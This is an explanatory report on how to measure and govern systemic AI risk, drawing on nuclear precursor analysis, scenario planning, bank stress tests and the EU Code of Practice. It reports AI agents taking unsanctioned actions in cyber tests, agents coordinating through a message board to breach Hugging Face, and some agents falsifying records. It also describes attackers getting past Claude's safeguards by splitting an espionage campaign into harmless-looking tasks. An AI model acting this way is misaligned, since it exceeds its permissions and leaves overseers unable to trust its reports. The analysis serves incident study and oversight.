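Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but that average depends heavily on which models AISI happened to test most.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the headline figure might have been about 20 per cent, and without Mythos 5 it would have been about 1 per cent. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts, files and offers of cooperation that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules.

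Anthropic's review counted six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times as high, although both come from cyber tests with safeguards switched off. The two figures could both be correct, because they are averages over different tasks, models and levels of internet access.

Ordinary use differs even more from these tests. Most people don't ask an AI agent to break into a network, and the developer's safeguards are normally on. OpenAI tested how often a model compromised infrastructure during the hacking benchmark and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. To get from a test to ordinary use, an assessor would have to calculate

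Overall rate = (share of tasks like the test × rate in those tasks) + (share of all other tasks × rate in those tasks)

Suppose that one task in 10,000 resembles AISI's exercise and that normal safeguards cut the 8 per cent rate a hundredfold. The first part of the formula gives about 8 incidents per 100 million tasks, or roughly one a day if people set 10 million tasks daily. If agents also misbehave in one in a million of the other tasks, that adds about ten incidents a day. The second part would make up most of the total, and AISI's test provides no information about it. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

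### An attack with people behind it

In November 2025, Anthropic described a real cyber espionage campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company said that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had got into a small number of them. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people approved the important steps and, unlike in the three test cases, chose the targets.

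The campaign shows that capable attackers want this kind of help and can get it from a commercial model with its safeguards on. The attackers divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company. Critics of capability tests can no longer object that nobody has tried to use these skills in a real attack or that a developer's safeguards would be enough to prevent one.

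How much the AI added is much less certain. A state-backed group could have attacked the same organisations without it, perhaps more slowly or with more staff, so the share of the work Claude did doesn't measure its uplift. Some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining also didn't work, so people had to check its results. The account comes from the company whose product the attackers used, and outside security researchers complained that it contained too little technical detail to verify.

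### Closeness to disaster in the nuclear industry

Airlines, hospitals and factories learn from near misses as well as accidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts their formal reporting systems with the much sparser records for AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also estimates how close each event came to damaging a reactor core.

In 1978, the Lewis panel recommended analysing warning events with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program the following year, after the Three Mile Island accident. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the program aimed from the start to measure the combined risk from all operating plants.

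The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts use a plant risk model to score an event. They treat the failures that occurred as certain and estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, called the conditional core damage probability. If equipment was out of order but nothing set off an emergency, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if this probability or increase is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

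Suppose that a plant loses power from the grid and has two backup generators, each with a 2 per cent chance of failing. If both fail, there is a 10 per cent chance that operators cannot restore power in time. Assuming that the generators fail independently, the conditional probability of core damage is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00004

or 4 in 100,000. If one generator is already out for repair that day, the probability is 0.02 × 0.1, or 2 in 1,000. The second event came 50 times closer to disaster, though from outside the two would look the same.

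How dramatic an event looks is a poor guide to its score. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana burned for 41 minutes and shut down the reactor. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the event a conditional probability of 6 in a million, below the threshold of 18 in a million for that kind of event at Waterford, so it was not counted as a precursor. The same report counts a failed gasket on an emergency generator at another plant as a precursor.

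US nuclear plants must report safety-related events, and the NRC received 165 reports in 2024. It classed nine of the reported events as precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor that the plant had not reported, so even a compulsory system misses cases. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the programme assessed 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, of which 262 passed the one-in-a-million threshold.

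Scoring also shows that a simple count can mislead. Of the 74 precursors in the decade to 2024, two accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. Preventing either of those two would have reduced the total risk much more than halving the number of minor events.

### Can AI incidents be scored this way?

METR grades its 44 incidents on two scales: how far an agent exceeded its instructions and how much it did to hide this. The grades depend on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent, from routine checks to an active investigation. As in the nuclear method, the assessment depends on which barriers remained. But the grades are ranks rather than probabilities, and a Claude model assigns the scores within each grade.

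To turn ranks into probabilities, analysts would need to define a final harm for each risk, as core damage is for reactors. They would also need a model of the barriers to that harm and the chance that each one fails. Nobody has good enough data to estimate these chances for AISI's case, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance that the maintainer would accept the malicious code, a 30 per cent chance that later checks would miss it, and a 1 per cent chance that it would then cause a large-scale disaster. The conditional probability of disaster would be 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.01, or 6 in 10,000. If the last figure were 10 per cent, the result would be ten times as high.

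The NRC can estimate how often a generator fails because plants have tested similar generators for decades. An AI monitoring system may have to monitor a much more capable model within months, so its past failure rate goes out of date. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But its review used monitors that it had improved with hindsight from the incident, and success on a past case is weak evidence about the next one.

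Agents may also interfere with the evidence. None of METR's 44 incidents involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing evidence from its logs. But in the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification by agents in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated. Investigators therefore need logs that agents cannot alter.

For now, experts can only judge informally how serious an incident was. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Neither description includes how many barriers were left or how likely they were to fail.

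Companies can learn from near misses without a full scoring system, but someone has to pass the information on. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. The people handling a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

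If companies do this, the most useful records will be of near misses, the number of tasks agents carried out, and the safeguards in place each time. The Code of Practice's duties to monitor models after release could produce some of this data. But the July attack and AISI's incident happened during internal testing, so records that begin at release would have missed both.

### What the absence of large attacks shows

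No publicly known AI-enabled attack has killed large numbers of people or shut down a country's infrastructure. This is stronger evidence that the risk is low if a high risk would probably have led to such an attack by now, and if someone would probably have recognised AI's part in it.

If an official thinks the annual chance of a large attack is equally likely to be 40 per cent or 1 per cent, a year without one should lower the probability of the higher figure from 50 to about 38 per cent, because such a year is more likely if the lower figure is right. If investigators would recognise AI's role in only half of such attacks, a year without a recognised case should lower it only to about 45 per cent. Anthropic's two unaware victims and the four days before OpenAI connected itself to the Hugging Face attack suggest that the chance of missing AI's role is not small, although a very destructive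 attack would get far more scrutiny.

The absence of cases is most informative about attacks that are quick and cheap. Criminals can send millions of fraudulent messages within days of a model's release, so if the model made fraud far more successful, losses should soon rise. A biological attack might take years to prepare, so a year without one after the release of a model that could help is very weak evidence that the risk is low.

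Quiet years also become weaker evidence when a much more capable model appears. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's 32-step network attack, is half a year old, so earlier years without a major AI-enabled cyber-attack are weak evidence about models with that ability. By the formula for quiet years, half a year without such an attack rules out only annual probabilities above 99.75 per cent. Even this bound assumes that attackers had access to such models throughout, but Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview.

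Some of the evidence from the years without mass-casualty attacks using chatbots also applies to new models. Chatbots have been able to explain a good deal of science since 2023, and hundreds of millions of people use them. If many of those people wanted to cause mass deaths and lacked only an explanation, such attacks would probably have happened by now. Either few people want to, or those who do still lack materials, practical skill or patience. A better model doesn't make more people want to kill, so a lack of motive should continue to limit the risk, but a lack of skill may not.

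## Scenarios, stress tests and structured foresight

Tests and incident records describe things that have already happened, if only in a laboratory. Planners can also start from a harm that nobody has seen, and work out how it would unfold and what it would damage before estimating its probability. This order suits gradual harms, which fit badly into an event tree because their causes feed back on one another. If a country's courts and newspapers slowly lose their independence, for example, a weak press makes it easier to appoint loyal judges, who then make it easier to weaken the press further.

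Interacting AI agents are also hard to fit into an event tree, because they can cause harm together even when no single agent fails. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, separates failures that arise between two or more agents from failures of a single one. Suppose a million households let AI agents charge their home batteries whenever electricity is cheapest. If all the agents choose 3 a.m., they create a new peak in demand and may overload the grid, although each did what its owner wanted. An analyst who lists the ways each part can fail will miss this risk. Darius and colleagues look for such risks by writing scenarios, including one about smart electricity grids and one about social welfare. They draw diagrams of the agents in a system, and others that trace step by step how the agents' interactions affect the whole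 system.

### Building a set of futures

The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous in the early 1970s, when its planners described a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 crisis. This success is weak evidence for the method, since companies rarely publicise the scenarios they prepared for that did not happen.

A typical exercise starts with a question and a date. Suppose a government wants to know how dependent its public services could be on AI by 2035. Planners first list the drivers, meaning the forces that could change the answer, such as prices, staffing, regulation and public trust. They keep the ones that matter most and are hardest to predict. Here these might be the number of AI suppliers and whether public agencies keep staff who can do the work without AI. Combining the two gives four contrasting futures:

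| | Agencies keep skilled staff | Agencies lose skilled staff |
|---|---|---|
| Many suppliers | An outage is a nuisance | Agencies can change supplier but can't work without one |
| One dominant supplier | Agencies can refuse a bad contract for a while | The supplier sets the terms, and an outage stops services |

The planners then write each future as a story with dates and causes, and check whether its parts fit together. They would need to explain, for example, how agencies could keep their skilled staff while cutting all training. With more drivers, the check has to be systematic. Six drivers with three possible values each give 729 combinations, far too many to write up, but planners only need to check 135 pairs of values from different drivers. If they find that two values can't occur together, they can strike out every combination that contains both.

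Finally, the planners choose warning signs that would show which future is approaching. The share of officials who use AI is a poor sign, because it would rise in all four futures. A better one is how much work an office completes on a day without AI, because the result would differ between futures and officials could measure it every year.

The result depends heavily on who takes part. A group of procurement officials might never consider that a foreign government could order the supplier to cut off the service, and no consistency check would reveal the omission.

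Scenarios can also describe the technology itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, considers several paths for AI progress to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy runs short. It could also continue at its recent pace, or speed up sharply if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. Without choosing between these paths, an official can check whether a planned safeguard would still work on the fastest one. A rule that takes three years to write may be adequate if progress levels off but useless if progress accelerates. AISI's estimates of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that AI systems can complete have fallen, which may be a warning sign of the fast path, though the estimates cover only one skill.

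### Storytellers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues want to combine scenario writing with insurance. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Once a scenario describes a catastrophe that nobody had thought of, underwriters, who price risks for insurers, can estimate its frequency and cost.

Their model is an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. In one case, the Treasury asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive material over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday in September 2023. No such attack had ever happened, but the Treasury specified the street corner, wind direction and affected area, so insurers could work out which customers were inside the zone and estimate the property damage, lost business and workers' compensation claims.

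Carpenter and colleagues propose that a public or private agency write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, one at a time. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often each catastrophe would occur and how much it would cost. The agency adds these figures to the estimates for catastrophes that have already happened, publishes the scenario with the revised total, and starts again. It stops when what it expects to learn from another round is no longer worth the cost. A scenario is most useful if it includes at least one point where a different action would have prevented the loss, so that officials can see where to intervene.

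The paper also gives a formula for what an analyst misses by looking only at the past. Let λ be the frequency of an imagined catastrophe per year, ξ its average cost, and π the chance that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. The average amount missed each year is

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If the catastrophe happens once in 200 years on average and costs €10 billion, its expected cost is €50 million a year. An analyst with a 20 per cent chance of thinking of it will underestimate that cost by €40 million on average.

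This calculation assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right. If they set the frequency three times too high, their total will be €100 million too high, which is a worse error than missing €40 million. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for imagined catastrophes can't be checked against real events, but they assume in their model that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero. They also argue that even a biased choice of scenarios is better than none, which is true only if the frequencies and costs attached to those scenarios are roughly right. The Treasury's exercise offers limited support for these assumptions, because the Treasury asks insurers to estimate losses but not the frequency of attacks, which is much harder to estimate.

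Separating writers from underwriters is meant to control exaggeration. Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist John Carroll, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election thought his victory more likely than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning did. A writer who has spent weeks imagining a catastrophe is therefore a poor judge of its probability. If the underwriters share the writer's alarm, a single inflated estimate could push the total past the level at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology. This is most likely in the early rounds, when few other estimates can offset it.

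Separation can't remove the problem entirely, because the underwriters still have to read the story. The details that let them estimate the damage also make the story more convincing. An agency could reduce this effect by asking one group to estimate the damage from the full story and another to estimate the frequency from a short summary.

Carpenter and colleagues also warn that scenario writers may favour dramatic events or ones that resemble familiar disasters. They add that published scenarios may give attackers ideas, and that an AI system with harmful aims could avoid the actions people have prepared for, so some scenarios might have to stay secret. Nobody has yet tried the full procedure on AI risks, and Carpenter and colleagues say that trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

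### AI agents as scenario writers

Experts take a long time to write good scenarios. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia et al., 2026) examined whether language models could do part of this work. It used the Futures Wheel, a method in which people write a development in the middle of a page and ask, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" They write the answers around it, then ask the same question about each answer. Three rounds are usually enough.

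The researchers applied the method to four products: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that would match people who want to end their lives with service providers. The chatbot is already widely used, while the matching app exists only as a concept.

Six AI agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, worked through the wheel separately. The researchers gave each agent a different attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic, because in a pilot without these roles over 90 per cent of the final consequences were negative. In the third round, the agents had to describe systemic consequences, using a definition adapted from the Code of Practice. Language models then separated the risks from the benefits and removed duplicates. The researchers ran the process 30 times for each product. An average run produced 86 consequences for the toy, which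 came down to 27 distinct risks, and 110 for the griefbot, which came down to 47.

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople each filled in a similar wheel alone, and 36 of them could ask an AI for help. Another 170 experts then rated 110 of the risks generated by the agents, and a further 120 rated 89 of those generated by people. Neither group knew where the risks came from. They judged whether each risk was systemic and rated qualities such as likelihood, severity, plausibility and novelty on five-point scales. Seven senior specialists also gave interviews and rated risks from both sources.

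The experts classed 103 of the agents' 110 risks as systemic. Without AI help, the human experts had listed only 7 to 17 risks per product. The share of these that raters classed as systemic ranged from 12 per cent for the griefbot to 100 per cent for the assisted-dying app. Raters thought the risks listed by humans were less original than the agents', but more likely and more severe.

The agents scored high partly because they were told to write about systemic consequences and used matching vocabulary. For example, one risk they gave for the companion chatbot was that cybersecurity threats would multiply and disrupt international digital commerce. Describing a consequence as international does not explain how a companion chatbot would cause it.

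The senior specialists were stricter and accepted about 75 per cent of the agents' risks as systemic. One objected that data breaches could happen with any AI product. Another doubted that griefbots could cause "a collapse of social cohesion". The three who judged the griefbot's risks also disagreed with one another, accepting 53, 72 and 78 per cent of them.

The ratings are even less useful for judging plausibility. The agents' risks scored 3.81 out of 5 for the toy and 3.73 for the assisted-dying app, although early versions of the toy were already in homes and nobody had built the app. The raters may therefore have been responding mainly to how reasonable each sentence sounded. Different people rated the agents' risks and the human ones, so small differences between the two sets are also unreliable.

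People contributed risks that depended on knowing how others live. The senior specialists added 19 risks, including the risk that a child might tell the toy about abuse and nobody would alert the school or the police. They also suggested that children might grieve when a company discontinued a toy they loved. Laypeople wrote more about personal threats, such as losing a job or no longer knowing what is real.

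More runs would probably not have filled these gaps. Repeated runs covered nearly the same themes, and the number of new risks levelled off after about 20 runs. Thirty runs of one model are therefore closer to one person's repeated attempts than to the views of 30 people. All three language models tested identified almost no environmental consequences, whereas the specialists who reviewed the toy raised electronic waste.

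Fröhling and colleagues recommend using AI agents to widen the list of risks and experts to judge it. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) offers some support for this division of work. In that study, teams that began with risks from a network of AI agents identified more second- and third-order risks than teams that began with practitioners' risks. However, a longer list may also contain more risks that will never happen.

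### Measuring exposure to a bad week

Bank regulators regularly use stress tests to prepare for crises whose probability they can't estimate well. They define a bad scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and calculate each bank's exposure, meaning how much it would lose in that scenario.

The same approach works for dependence on AI. Suppose that 1,000 firms, each with revenue of €1 million a week, all rely on one AI model, and that the model fails for a week. (These figures are invented.)

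| Firms | Fallback | Revenue lost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Switch to another AI supplier | 5% | €30m |
| 300 | Do the work by hand | 30% | €90m |
| 100 | None | 100% | €100m |

The direct loss is €220 million if every plan works. But the other supplier may have spare capacity for only 200 of the 600 firms that want to switch. The remaining 400 would then have to work by hand, raising the total by €100 million to €320 million. Each firm's plan looked sensible on its own, so a regulator who checked the plans one at a time would have missed the problem.

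The losses also spread to other businesses. If every euro lost costs them a further 30 cents, and their losses spread at the same rate, the total is €320 million divided by 0.7, or about €457 million. The test can be used to compare remedies too. Including these knock-on effects, enough spare capacity for all 600 firms would save about €143 million, while teaching the 100 firms with no fallback to work by hand would save €100 million.

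### CoVaR and SRISK

Economists have developed more formal measures of how one bank's trouble relates to that of the rest of the financial system. CoVaR, which Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier introduced, builds on value at risk, a threshold that losses exceed only rarely, for example in 5 per cent of weeks. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole financial system given that one institution is in distress. Suppose the system's losses exceed €10 billion in 5 per cent of weeks when a bank is in its normal state, and exceed €25 billion in 5 per cent of weeks when the bank is in distress. The difference of €15 billion, called ΔCoVaR, indicates how closely the bank's distress is tied to the system's. It doesn't prove that the bank causes the losses, because a recession could hurt both the bank and the system.

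SRISK, which Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle developed, looks in the other direction and estimates how much capital one institution would lack in a general crisis. If *D* is the institution's debt, *W* the market value of its shares, *k* the share of its assets that it should hold as capital, and *L* the fraction of their value that the shares would be expected to lose in the crisis, then

SRISK = *k* × *D* − (1 − *k*) × *W* × (1 − *L*)

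A bank with €900 billion of debt, shares worth €100 billion and a required capital ratio of 8 per cent looks safe in normal times. If its shares lost 60 per cent of their value in a crisis, its capital shortfall would be €35.2 billion (72 − 36.8).

An AI version of CoVaR would measure how much worse losses across the economy become when a particular model fails. An AI version of SRISK would measure how much backup capacity a firm would lack during a general outage. Both would be difficult to calculate at present because there have been few long outages of widely used AI models to learn from, whereas economists estimate the banking measures from years of share prices. Regulators would first need to know which firms depend on which models and how long each firm could manage without them.

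### Fleets of agents that share a model

Nagaraj and Lee apply banking methods to "fleets", groups of AI agents that run on the same model. Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying together the probability of default, the share of the outstanding amount they would lose and the outstanding amount itself. For an agent, Nagaraj and Lee multiply together the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can affect.

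They then consider how harm spreads from one agent to another. As in an epidemic, whether a fault dies out or spreads widely depends on how many others each faulty agent passes it to. If the average is 0.8, a single fault eventually affects about five agents. At 0.95 it affects about 20, and above 1 it can spread through much of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into separate groups slows the spread, but cutting the technical links between agents may not be enough if a compromised agent persuades others to act harmfully. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through messages, so this possibility is not purely theoretical.

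Nagaraj and Lee find that AI agents have no equivalent of the capital a bank uses to absorb bad loans, because money can't restore a destroyed medical record. They conclude that monitoring can't remove the shared risk of irreversible harm, and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model before something goes wrong. This conclusion depends partly on their assumption that no review can stop an irreversible action in time, which may not hold if a person has to approve every large payment or deletion before it takes effect. Using several models also means relying on some that are less reliable than the best one.

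### How often the bad week comes

A stress test doesn't show how often the bad state occurs, but officials can sometimes make a decision with only a rough estimate. Suppose the spare capacity costs €5 million a year to maintain and would save €143 million per outage. It pays for itself if such outages happen more often than about once in 29 years. Two officials who estimate the frequency at once in five years and once in 20 can therefore agree to buy it. If one of them thinks it is once in 100 years, the stress test can't resolve their disagreement.

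This calculation requires putting a price on the damage, which is reasonable for lost revenue but not for the loss of independent courts. For a slow decline of that kind, officials would do better to agree in advance on warning signs, such as a government ignoring court rulings more often, and on how they will respond to them.

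## What the EU Code of Practice requires of model developers

Article 55 of the AI Act gives developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate their models with methods that reflect the state of the art, including tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. They must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure from theft and attack. The article does not specify how to assess a risk or how much risk is acceptable.

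*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments, and Commitments 2 to 4 give the procedure for assessing systemic risks. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. However, following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Developers who don't sign have to show another way that they meet Article 55. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and it sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

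A developer who signs first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes in general how it will assess risks and respond to them. Before it releases a particular model, it carries out a full assessment and sends the AI Office a Model Report with the results. These are the main steps:

| Step (Measure) | What the developer must do | Are numbers required? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks (2.1) | Include the four specified risks and look for others | No |
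| Write risk scenarios (2.2) | Describe how each risk could materialise | No |
| Gather background information (3.1) | Use methods such as literature reviews, incident data and expert panels | No |
| Evaluate the model (3.2) | Run state-of-the-art tests | Test results |
| Model the risk (3.3) | Trace the paths from the model to the harm | No |
| Estimate the risk (3.4) | State the probability and severity of harm | No, words are enough |
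| Monitor after release (3.5) | Collect information on use and effects | No |
| Decide whether the risk is acceptable (4.1) | Compare the model with measurable risk tiers | Usually test results |

A developer can complete every step without giving a numerical probability. It must estimate when it will have a model that reaches a higher risk tier, but it can give a range of dates.

### Which risks a developer must assess

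Suppose a developer is about to release a model that writes software well and can work for hours without supervision. The developer can't leave out cyber offence by arguing that a serious attack is unlikely, because it is one of the four specified risks that every assessment must cover. The developer must decide for itself which other risks to include, and its judgement of how plausible they are has legal consequences.

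Under Measure 2.1, the developer starts by listing "risks that could stem from the model and be systemic". These may be risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In doing so, the developer must take account of background research, incidents and near misses involving this model or similar ones, and relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel. It then analyses where each risk might come from. Possible sources include the model's capabilities, such as long-term planning; its tendencies, such as colluding with other models; and circumstances such as the number of users or a lack of human oversight.

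Finally, the developer decides which risks on the list are systemic. Samwald and colleagues call three characteristics essential, all from the Act's definition: the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale. The six contributing characteristics, such as speed and irreversibility, only inform the decision.

A very plausible harm can still fail this test. For example, a developer might find in its records that some people talk to the model for hours a day and stop seeing their friends. Public mental health is among the Code's examples, and the model may have millions of users. But much weaker chatbots can have the same effect, so the developer could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities.

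Now suppose that thousands of companies let agents built on the model maintain their software, and a shared flaw makes all the agents break that software on the same day. This has never happened, but only very capable models can do such work unsupervised, and the flaw would spread through every product that used the model. The developer would find it harder to leave out this risk than the first one, despite having less evidence for it.

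The Code sets no minimum probability for including a risk. When in doubt, developers must interpret the criteria in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm. An unlikely harm may therefore belong on the list if it would be very severe. Samwald and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, particularly where the data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and want developers to extrapolate current trends in adoption and research. A lack of data and the small number of companies using such agents today are therefore poor reasons to drop a risk.

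Developers have an incentive to keep the list short because each risk on it requires scenarios, tests, a risk model, an estimate and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The Model Report must describe how the developer identified risks, so the AI Office can question an omission. The Code does not clearly require developers to give a reason for each risk they reject, though they must keep track of their key decisions in case the AI Office asks.

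### From scenarios to tests

Measure 2.2 calls for "appropriate" scenarios for each risk and lets the developer decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. For cyber offence, one scenario might describe a criminal group using the new model to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom. SaferAI needed nine scenarios to cover only part of the risk from cyber-attacks, but a developer might judge that two are enough.

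The choice of attacker in a scenario also affects the tests, because testers must be at least as good at getting dangerous work out of the model as that attacker would be. Matching a hobbyist takes much less effort than matching a state's hackers. A developer who leaves out the most capable attackers could therefore get a reassuring result without breaking any rule about testing, so officials should read the scenarios before looking at the scores.

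Measure 3.1 lists eight example methods for gathering background information: web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, reviews of training data, incident records, forecasts of general trends, expert interviews or panels, and surveys or consultations with the public. Developers can therefore use experts' probabilities and forecasts as evidence, but they don't have to use any particular method. The Code also doesn't explain how to weigh conflicting sources, such as the Delphi study and the forecasting panels.

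The requirements for testing the model are much stricter. Under Measure 3.2, tests must be "at least state-of-the-art", and some must be open-ended so that testers can find behaviour they were not looking for. The examples include benchmarks, simulations, trials of how much a model helps people, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it. Results must be accurate within the test, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible.

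Several of these rules address known weaknesses of capability tests. Developers must minimise the risk that a model scores too low because testers gave it too little computing power or poor tools, or because it hid its abilities. The Model Report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office does not see only examples the developer picked. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most tests. That is enough time to run many cyber simulations, but the trial with 153 laboratory novices took longer, running from June to August.

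Qualified outsiders must test the model too, unless it is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find anyone suitable. If the developer can't find anyone, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Who counts as qualified is still under discussion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on this question. The AI Office has also invited experts to a workshop on evaluation in the Commission's *Call for participants*.

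### Modelling and estimating the harm

Risk modelling under Measure 3.3 means "specifying pathways" by which a risk might materialise. The developer must build on its scenarios and use the evidence it has gathered. SaferAI's method and a fault tree would both fit. A careful written account of how the criminals get from the model's advice to a closed hospital might fit too, since numbers aren't part of the definition.

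Measure 3.4 then requires developers to estimate "the probability and severity of harm", and the estimate may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". For the hospital scenario, one developer might write "probability: unlikely, impact: high". Another, with the same evidence, might estimate a 1 to 5 per cent chance per year and €1 billion to €10 billion in damage. The second answer implies an expected loss of €10 million to €500 million a year. That range is wide, but an official could compare it with the cost of a safeguard or with another developer's range. The Code also accepts the format of the first answer, which allows neither comparison.

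The method behind the estimate must still be "at least state-of-the-art", so the AI Office could ask why a developer expressed the estimate in words when researchers have published ways of calculating figures. The developer could reply that those figures depend on a few experts' guesses and would look more precise than they are. Both positions are reasonable for cyber-attacks, but the developer's is stronger for loss of control because nobody has a tested model of the steps leading to it.

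The Model Report must also compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities. This comparison is useful even without numbers, because it shows how much the developer relies on its safeguards. If a dangerous model is acceptable only because filters block malicious requests, a jailbreak like the one AISI developed in six hours could invalidate much of the assessment.

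### Monitoring and incidents

After release, developers must gather information about the model's capabilities, behaviour and effects. Measure 3.5's examples include user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-protecting records of use. Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe. Developers may not normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

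The AI Office discussed records of use with companies that have signed the Code at the fourth meeting of their Signatory Taskforce, on 17 July 2026. Maiziere (2026) reports in *Dispatch from Brussels* that the Office described evidence of actual use as a complement to tests before release and as relevant to several stages of the risk assessment. The Code has required monitoring after release since its publication a year earlier, so Digital Magazin, a German trade publication, overstates what was new when it presents this as a change from one-off testing to continuous observation.

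Usage records can show how often something goes wrong in ordinary tasks, which cyber tests can't. But usage records can't show this for open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

Serious incidents have separate reporting deadlines, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement. A first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

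The Code's ninth commitment applies this duty "along the entire model lifecycle", according to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs. The duty can therefore cover harm during internal tests, which monitoring after release would miss. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. If that attack counts as a serious incident under the Code, the first report was due by 25 July.

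### Risk tiers and safety margins

Commitment 4 requires developers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For each specified risk, they must define measurable risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities", including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

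METR has published a sample framework for developers to draw on. An invented entry for cyber offence, much shorter than a real one, could look like this:

| Tier | What the model can do | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed up routine work for skilled attackers | Ordinary filters and monitoring |
| 2 | Complete a simulated attack on a weakly defended network in at least half of attempts | Only vetted users can use its full hacking skills |
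| 3 | Do the same against active defenders | No release |

The developer must apply its tiers with a safety margin. Suppose the new model completes the simulated attack in two of ten attempts. That 20 per cent success rate is well below tier 2, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 56 per cent, so ten attempts are too few to rule tier 2 out. The developer could treat the model as having reached tier 2 or run more attempts. If 20 of 100 attempts succeeded, the interval would narrow to about 13 to 29 per cent.

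More attempts reduce only one kind of uncertainty. Samwald and colleagues also want the margin to allow for improvements after the assessment, safeguards that fail, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. If a developer's last three models were more capable than its tests had shown, it should widen the margin for the fourth. The Code gives no formula for this and sets no minimum margin.

Verbal estimates make the decision on overall risk harder. If a model poses ten independent risks, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm in a year, the chance of at least one such harm is about 10 per cent. A developer that has only rated each risk "low" cannot combine them in this way.

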